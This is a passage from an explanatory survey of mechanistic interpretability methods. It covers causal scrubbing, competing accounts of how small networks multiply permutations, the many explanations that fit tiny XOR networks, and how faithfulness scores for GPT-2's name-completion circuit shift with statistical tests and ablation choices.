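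Finally, a score doesn't show how a component works inside if the hypothesis treats it as one unit. Suppose a module adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, while under a rival account it adds the last two first. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so both accounts pass a test of the module as a whole. To tell them apart, researchers have to make a claim about the intermediate sum. If the rival account were right, replacing the intermediate sum for (1, 4, 2) with the one for (3, 5, 1) wouldn't change the output, because the last two numbers add up to 6 in both. But the module stores 3 + 5 = 8 for the second input, so after the swap it outputs 10 instead of 7. Swaps inside the network distinguished the two depth tests for the parenthesis checker in the same way.

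### Adding an adversary

Redwood Research proposed having an adversary try to break a hypothesis by adding whatever details most change the scrubbed network's behaviour. In the copying example, the adversary adds the suppressing head. Scrubbing then has to preserve that head's contribution, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 2. The intact network's logit difference is 3, so the hypothesis must be missing something else. In the noise example, the adversary specifies that the two errors have to come from the same input, which brings the squared error back up to 4. A hypothesis passes only if no such addition changes the result much, so its author has an incentive to mention every mechanism that matters.

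The adversary helps with only some of the cases above. Adding detail can't separate the city from the country if the dataset contains no prompt on which they differ. It also doesn't help with the estimates that are 2 too high if the test compares averages, because restoring the component leaves the average at 2. The team also had no general way to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways, so the scheme remained a proposal.

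Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an adversary for a related purpose. They split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple pieces, of which the model should need only a few on any given input. If a piece is unnecessary on an input, removing it should do no harm, whichever other unnecessary pieces are removed with it. An earlier version of the method checked random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations that do the most damage and train the pieces to withstand them. This search covers only ablations that the account already permits, and it can find failures that random sampling would rarely hit.

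### The researchers' later verdicts

A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented on the original post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They could say what the algorithm computed, but not whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or basically wrong. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. They suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they helped with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

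In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of causal scrubbing's eight authors, still considered the metric the most reasonable one available by a wide margin. But he described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months later, and he was glad they did. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy, or that interpretability research would ever do so.

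Shlegeris also suggested reasons why few others had taken up the method. He said it is moderately annoying to implement and makes researchers' explanations look bad, because in his view they are bad. He added that the field cares little about checking faithfulness, and that his team had failed to convince many people that a low score meant an explanation was seriously unfaithful. Another reason may be the computation required, which a commenter in the same discussion confirmed can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

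In reply to the review, one researcher agreed that disappointing scores had discouraged people, but pointed to a fair amount of success on small models. This researcher had used their own version of causal scrubbing to check a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and the explanation held up well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles.

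These successes are compatible with Shlegeris's pessimism, since a network trained on modular arithmetic may contain a short, exact algorithm that a person can write down in full, while one trained on ordinary text may not. Still, the scores in *Causal Scrubbing* come from two small networks, so they are weak evidence about what is possible in larger ones. The induction result also supports a less pessimistic reading, in which the well-known explanation was far too simple but four revisions, such as matching more than one token, recovered much of what it missed.

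### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work tends to borrow part of causal scrubbing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most of their weights set to zero, so that the circuits would be small enough to understand. They took inspiration from causal scrubbing but found that their circuits were not fully faithful by its standards. Swapping activations that should have been equivalent worked for some tasks and failed for others. Replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from random text also degraded the circuits much more than replacing them with averages, and the team settled for averages.

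They defended this choice by arguing that an unusual activation matters only if the circuit depends on it, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help. They also confirmed that ablating the circuit destroyed performance, but that check would not catch every omission. In Redwood's dropout example, a circuit could leave out the module that has a backup and still pass. The result lends some support to Shlegeris, because these models were built to be easy to interpret and their circuits still fell short.

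*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the principle to a case where the right answer is known. The researchers specify the random process that generates the data, so they can compare a proposed set of internal states with the true process. The proposed states must predict transitions in held-out data and pass causal tests. The researchers also run the same analysis on an untrained transformer for comparison.

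In a textbook account of the field, Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. Yet they present the previous-token head and the induction head as sufficient for induction in a two-layer model. This can be consistent with the 35% score, because two such heads could complete a clean sequence like "A B C A B" and still explain only part of what induction heads do on web text. A reader who learned only the two-head account would not know about that gap.

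## Small networks with more than one explanation that fits

Most of the rival explanations that Redwood Research tested were refinements of its own, but rival explanations can also differ on which algorithm a network runs. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small network, which multiplies permutations, and each described a different algorithm. In 2025, a fourth team used networks so small that it could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed the usual tests. For one network with six hidden neurons, more than 45,000 explanations passed.

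### The multiplication task

A permutation is a rearrangement of items, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. For example, swapping the first and third items of 1 2 3 4 gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing that gives 4 1 2 3, so the product is the permutation that turns 1 2 3 4 into 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. The 24 permutations of four items form a group called S4. This means that the product of any two is also in the set, and that for each permutation, the set contains one that undoes it.

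The disputed networks mostly worked on S5, the 120 permutations of five items. Given permutations a and b, the network has to output their product ab, which means doing b and then a. Each neuron in its one hidden layer adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A final layer turns the neurons' outputs into a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. The question is how these operations multiply permutations.

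### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the product. The simplest useful one for S5 is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 permutations. On this account the network takes three steps:

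1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c, and use the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace) as the logit for c.

The trace is largest for the permutation that leaves everything in place, which step 3 produces when c is the right answer. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of items left in place minus one, so it is 4 when c is right and 2 when c differs from the right answer by one swap.

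The evidence looked strong. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign and standard representations together accounted for almost all the variation in the numbers looked up for a and b, and for 84.8% of the variance of the logits. When the team removed the standard matrix for ab from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 that would result from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone had no effect.

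The explanation was weakest at step 2, because the matrix for ab accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons that used the standard representation. The team worked out the multiplication explicitly for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, but not for the standard representation, where the matrices are 4 × 4. The networks also learned the standard representation much more often than S5's other representation with 4 × 4 matrices, for reasons that remained unexplained. The other representation should perform slightly better for weights of the same overall size.

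### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and concluded that the network works by elimination. In their example, a neuron tests whether the item that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. Suppose b moves that item to place m, and a moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The item ends in place 1 exactly when m = k. The neuron adds 2m − 6, which depends only on b, to 6 − 2k, which depends only on a. The sum is 2(m − k), which is zero only when the item ends in place 1.

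ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron is active only when m is greater than k. Another neuron, with the signs reversed, is active only when m is less than k. If either is active, the item has not ended in place 1, and the final layer can score the 24 answers that put it there below the rest. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place together rule out every answer except the right one.

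The name comes from group theory. The permutations that leave the fifth item in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S5. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth item to first place. Here m depends only on which of five cosets b belongs to, and k depends only on which of five cosets a belongs to. The account therefore predicts that each half of a neuron's input takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset.

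Across 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six items, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and the vast majority barely varied within a coset. Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account by altering 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of both halves of the neurons' inputs left accuracy at 100%, since m − k is zero exactly when k − m is. Reversing only one half reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron active whenever m and k differ, kept accuracy at 100% and reduced the loss. The team argued that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

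Much of the evidence for matrices also fits the coset account. An answer c and the true product ab share a coset of this kind whenever they send an item to the same place. If every active neuron had an equal effect, the logit for c would depend on how many items c and ab send to the same place. The trace in the standard representation is that number minus one. The two algorithms would then produce the same pattern of logits, so a close match between the logits and the trace isn't evidence for one over the other. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of the matrix lookup or the matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

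### A third account that joins them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, confirmed both teams' central observations. Each neuron draws on the matrix entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and its inputs are nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. But both teams had missed how the neurons fit together.

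The geometry is easiest to picture for S4, whose standard representation consists of rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron. Each matrix rearranges the four corners in the same way that its permutation rearranges four items. Wu and colleagues call a set of points that the matrices rearrange in this way a ρ-set, after the Greek letter rho, the usual symbol for a representation. For S5, the ρ-set of the standard representation is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

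Now draw a line through the shape and measure each corner's height along it. Those heights play the part of the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in the coset example. A neuron compares the height of the corner that b selects with the height of the corner that a selects, and the difference is zero when the corners are the same. In symbols, the contribution of one such group of neurons to the logit for c is

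−Σ (u · ρ(c)v) × ReLU(u · ρ(a)h − h · ρ(b)v),

where ρ(c) is the matrix for c, h is the direction of the line, and the sum runs over every pair of corners u and v. The ReLU factor is zero if ab moves v to u. The other factor is largest if c moves v to u. An active pair therefore counts most against answers that make a move the true product doesn't make.

This explanation fills gaps in both earlier accounts. It replaces the unexplained matrix multiplication with a comparison of heights, and it explains why the neurons use these particular values. Under the coset account, adding a constant to all five numbers in one half of a neuron's input and subtracting it from the other half would change nothing, but the trained neurons contain no such constant. Heights measured from the centre of the shape always average zero, so the new explanation accounts for its absence.

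The third account also explains the preference that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The network needs one neuron for each ordered pair of members of a ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five members, so it needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other 4 × 4 representation has ten and needs 100. Across the representations of S5, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation. This is good evidence because the frequencies came from the earlier paper, so Wu and colleagues could not have adjusted them to fit.

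### Proving accuracy from an explanation

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The simplest way to establish the accuracy is to run all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases are alike. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
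2. Calculate a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces the margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference.

If the margin is 10 and the logits could differ by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer. If they could differ by 12, the network might still be right, but the proof can't count that input as correct. A false explanation can only lower the bound or slow the proof. It can't raise the bound above the true accuracy, because a poor idealised network will be far from the real one.

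For the ρ-set account, one run of the idealised network covers every input pair, because its symmetry guarantees the same margin for all of them. Most of the computation goes into measuring how far the real network departs from the idealised one. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account | ρ-set account |
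|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron uses one representation | Explained | Partly explained | Explained |
| Inputs nearly constant on cosets | Not explained | Explained | Explained |
| How neurons combine a and b | Not explained | Partly explained | Explained |
| Average accuracy proved | No useful bound | 0% | 50.4% |

The 50.4% figure averages two very different groups. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The researchers could explain many of the failures. Some networks didn't use the same line for every neuron, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average bound was 91.7%. The third account is therefore well supported for about half of the networks and incomplete for the rest, although all the networks match the two earlier observations.

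The bound of zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues, who propose a rival explanation, were the ones who turned the informal account into a proof. They concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an account. Their control experiment is more worrying for the coset account. They repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so a false account would also have passed those tests.

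Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute as their main example of why the field needs shared auditing standards. They describe the first two papers as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. That overstates the difficulty, since both papers studied the same task and architecture, and Wu and colleagues did compare them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also advise running each method on a case where it should fail, which fits the dispute better. The control experiment was such a check, done a year after the claim it weakened.

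### Counting every explanation of a logic network

There may be three accounts of one network only because the first two teams stopped too early. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether an exhaustive search would find only one explanation that passes the usual tests. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

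Researchers can search for an explanation in two orders. The first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The team tried every possible circuit in the XOR network, running each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that made no errors.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, it computes OR. With a cut-off between 1 and 2, it computes AND. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that the values assigned to the neurons feeding into a neuron always determine its own assigned value. Many readings meet this rule. If two neurons have identical outputs, for instance, a researcher can read the first as OR and the second as AND, or the other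 way round, and the next layer can compute XOR under either reading. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

The second order, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that could implement it. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The team counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement and tested two as candidate algorithms. For each, they tried every set of neurons for the intermediate steps and scored it by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm, not counting any that were only narrower versions of another.

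These totals need careful interpretation because a circuit that works will often still work with a redundant neuron added, and the count includes both versions as separate explanations. Most researchers would not call the larger circuit a serious rival. The test was also lenient, because it only checked whether a circuit could do the job alone, not whether the intact network relied on it. But the finding that two different algorithms both achieved perfect scores doesn't depend on how anyone counts circuits.

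As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit a network rose from 38 to 910,000 when they searched for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction stopped being significant after four gates.

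The researchers could not list every circuit in a larger network, but they trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that reproduced those layers' output. In language models, which are much larger still, *Explanation Multiplicity* found that the median pair of circuits for the name-completion task shared only 4% of their connections.

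### When any algorithm fits any network

Méloux and colleagues assigned each intermediate step to particular neurons. Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers also use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually restricts the map to a rotation and learns one for which the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

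Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, when any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, given some assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the activations always identify the input, and that at each layer some activation produces each possible output. A complicated enough map can therefore send each swapped combination to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to produce the output.

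The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments included networks that could not. They took an algorithm for name completion with one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear, and tried to align it with language models from the Pythia family. With a flexible map, the alignment was perfect for untrained models with random weights. It also worked, though less accurately, on the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. Anyone who saw only the score for a trained model could have taken it as strong evidence that the model used the algorithm.

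Testing the map on sentences with names that hadn't appeared during fitting exposed the false alignments. The score dropped sharply because the map had learned facts about particular names that didn't carry over to new ones. Held-out sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this, so it matters how the held-out data differs from the data used for fitting.

### Limiting the maps, adding tests or accepting several accounts

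The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the scores of linear maps tracked the model's performance during training much more closely than the scores of flexible maps did. But some features may not be encoded linearly, so this restriction could hide a true explanation. The team could not give a principled rule for balancing a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and advised deciding case by case.

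Limiting the maps to simple ones removes many false alignments but not all of them. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. Yet a linear map can combine it with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swaps along the combined direction then make it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". They also found such misleading features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

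Another reply is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and a difference of one neuron seems a poor reason to choose one algorithm over another. They preferred to require a causal reason for leaving components out and to judge an explanation by several tests at once. The permutation dispute supports this, because measurements of single neurons couldn't decide between the matrix and coset accounts. Progress came from asking what else an account should explain, such as how the neurons work together and which representations networks prefer.

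It may also be reasonable to keep more than one explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different quantities and make the same predictions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small computational example. The task is to output "true" if two pairs of values both match or neither does. One program records whether each pair matches and compares the two records. The other records whether the first pair matches, works out the final answer directly from all four values, and copies that answer to the output.

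Changing only the first record changes the output of the first program but not of the second, so the record seems to matter only in the first. However, each program's variables can be calculated from the other's, and changing only the first record in the second program is the same as changing both records in the first. Once translated this way, the programs give the same output under every intervention. The remaining choice is which physical changes count as changing one variable, and limiting the permitted maps makes that choice. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that such questions are best settled by how well an account generalises and predicts.

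Accepting several explanations is harder to defend when they have only passed the same tests so far. Two of the 85 perfect XOR circuits may predict different results for an ablation that nobody has tried. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each variable. Someone who wants to edit one component needs to know the location, even if two explanations predict the output equally well.

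### How to generate rivals

Most researchers can't list every explanation, but they can construct a few rival ones by changing one part of their own at a time. These cases suggest four parts to change.

The most obvious way rival explanations can differ is in the algorithm they propose. A researcher can write down a second algorithm that gives the right answer on every input, then look for an intermediate value on which the two differ. For XOR, "A or B, but not both" includes a step that is true when both inputs are true, while both steps in "A without B, or B without A" are false for that input. A swap that changes only that value can distinguish the two explanations if the researcher has decided beforehand which neurons carry each step. If the researcher matches steps to neurons afterwards, both explanations may fit the result.

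A researcher can look for a rival circuit by repeating the search with part of the first circuit excluded. If another circuit performs equally well, the original result shows only that the first circuit is sufficient. The researcher can then ablate each circuit in the intact network to test which one the network relies on, although backup components can complicate the result.

An explanation can identify the right location in the network but the wrong variable. The head in the Colosseum example might carry a country instead of a city, and a neuron in the permutation network might respond to the whole permutation or only to where one item goes. To tell the last two apart, the researcher can choose permutations that send that item to the same place and differ in every other respect. If only the item's destination matters, the neuron's input should barely change. Stander and colleagues made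 this comparison for every permutation in their measurements on cosets, which is why that part of their evidence survived.

Finally, the behaviour may need more than one mechanism. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the sign and standard representations both contributed, but removing the sign part for ab from the hidden layer raised the loss only to 0.0009, compared with 7.55 for the standard part. A test of accuracy alone could easily miss the smaller mechanism. Different networks may also solve the same task differently. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, tried to prove a bound for each one, and found that about half didn't fit their account. They would have had no reason to suspect this if they had examined only a single network that did fit.

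## The name-completion circuit under statistical tests and different settings

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in a network with six hidden neurons, but nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers propose one circuit and score it. They have studied the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small the most, and its faithfulness score ranges from below 0% to above 100% depending on how they measure it. Two studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about what such variation means. One found that changing the analysis changes the explanation, while the other found that circuits with different connections carry out the same computation.

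### How the circuit picks the other name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again and break off just before the name of the person he gives a drink to. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, preferred "Mary" to "John" on 99.3% of such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the one that is left. The team found 26 heads that seem to do much the same:

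- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Induction heads send a similar signal, with help from previous-token heads.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
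- Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. One of them is layer 10, head 7, the head that McDougall and colleagues later studied in *Copy Suppression*.
- Backup name-mover heads normally do little of the copying, but take it over when the main name movers are disabled.

The team worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. The replacements came from versions of the sentence with three unrelated names. Further experiments tested what each head does. For example, the S-inhibition heads could be making the name movers avoid a particular name or a particular position. The team built prompts that separated the two signals and found that both matter, but position matters more. The position signal later became a test case for subspace patching.

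The team was surprised to find that ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit C, the team mean-ablated every head outside it, taking the averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the fact that a name should come next. F(C) is the average logit difference that remains, and F(M) is the value for the whole model, 3.56. The team used three criteria:

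- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model should still match after researchers remove any set K of the circuit's heads from both. The gap is |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.
- Minimality: each head v should make a difference once some other set K is gone. The difference is |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Completeness is meant to detect backup components that faithfulness misses. Suppose a model contains two circuits that can each do the task alone, and a researcher has found only one. Removing that circuit's components from both the proposed circuit and the full model leaves an empty circuit and a model that still works, so the difference in performance is large.

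The 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the team tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap. Random sets and whole classes produced small gaps, but the greedy search found a set with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in ways the team could not explain. Every head met the minimality criterion, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

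The team also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the faithfulness score did not justify including those heads. The simpler circuit was less complete in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The team measured all of these scores for attention heads only, leaving the MLP layers intact. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

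The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With that sentence added, the model wrongly preferred "John" on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This control shows that adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The result supports the general algorithm more than the claim that these 26 heads carry it out, because anyone who guessed that the model detects repetition could have made the same prediction.

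### Five hypothesis tests

A score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how well a wrong circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely under it. They decide this using a test statistic, a number calculated from the data.

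| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40–60% of prompts | Distance of that share from 50% | The intact model |
| Independence | Scores without the circuit are unrelated to the intact model's scores | A measure of dependence between the two | The same scores in shuffled order |
| Minimality | Removing a connection matters more than removing 90% of irrelevant ones | Share of irrelevant connections that matter less | Connections on random paths added to the circuit |
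| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than less than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | 100 random circuits of a chosen size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit is worse than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that do less damage | 100 random circuits from the rest of the model or all of it |

Equivalence, independence and minimality are strict tests. Their null hypotheses are that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data give enough evidence against it. Sufficiency and partial necessity are relaxed tests, whose null hypotheses are that the circuit is no different from a random one. To pass the sufficiency test at the usual 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

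This difference affects how strongly a pass supports a circuit. With too little data, almost any circuit would pass a strict test and fail a relaxed one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

The minimality test needs connections known to be irrelevant, but researchers don't know which ones are. The team therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing one of its connections. They compared this with the effect of removing each original connection, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

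### How the six circuits did

Two of the circuits were hard-coded using Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models. These circuits perform name completion, induction, docstring completion (predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation), and greater-than (completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73).

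| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits passed the equivalence test by design, because their outputs are identical to the full model's. Among the discovered circuits, the name-completion circuit came closest to passing. It outscored the model on 24% of prompts, compared with 3–10% for the others. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

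The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its dataset had only 40 sequences. An automated search had found this circuit in a two-layer model, so the result doesn't support the two-head account that scored 35% under causal scrubbing.

About 20% of the name-completion circuit's connections and about half of the greater-than circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues looked for a set K that would reveal each head's role, while the statistical test removes one connection from an otherwise complete circuit, so connections that compensate for each other can look unnecessary.

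All four discovered circuits did better on the relaxed tests. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful only than random circuits containing up to about 30% of the model, but in such small models, random circuits quickly come to include most of the right components as they grow. Chance alone therefore does not explain these circuits well. However, a random circuit is a weak comparison, and Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit would probably outperform it too.

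In the test of partial necessity, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model. Oddly, for the name-completion and greater-than circuits, replacing every activation in the model with one from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation, and the team concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

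### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the name-completion circuit fixed and changed how they tested it. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections matter at which positions, but ablated whole heads to get their 87% score. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at those positions, which is closer to the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's output does.

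Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered scores. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the prompt, and they rose as the team used more sentences to calculate the averages.

The circuit's score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. Averages also hid large differences between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

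Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. In the hard-coded network that counts the proportion of "x", one head needs the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling ablation leaves this information intact while zero ablation destroys it. The connection that carries it therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

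Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods against a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation, although the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the type of ablation each method used, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

For name completion, a circuit tested with zero ablation would have to include whatever makes the model expect a name. Mean ablation over sentences with other names leaves that expectation in place, so the circuit doesn't have to account for it. Researchers can choose between the two by stating which question they are asking. They can't settle the order of averaging or the number of sentences this way, because these change the score but not the question.

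### One task analysed 15,840 ways

These choices affect both which circuit researchers find and how they score it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examined a common automated method on three tasks and three architectures, and found that resampling the data or slightly changing the settings often produced a substantially different circuit.

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Mahale asked whether such differences would matter to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. If that documentation includes a circuit, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about it.

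Mahale tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, using a plan registered before the main run. The grid combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, up to four sources of replacement activations, four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a claim. The failures were spread very unevenly across metrics, with 13 among one metric's 3,960 specifications and 3,083 among another's. The metric with only 13 failures therefore supplied 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

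A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Nine different statements occurred. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where n is the number of specifications that gave a particular statement, the sum runs over all nine statements, and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% if all nine had been equally common. The most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the specifications, far below the 80% that Mahale set as the loosest standard for using a claim in official documentation.

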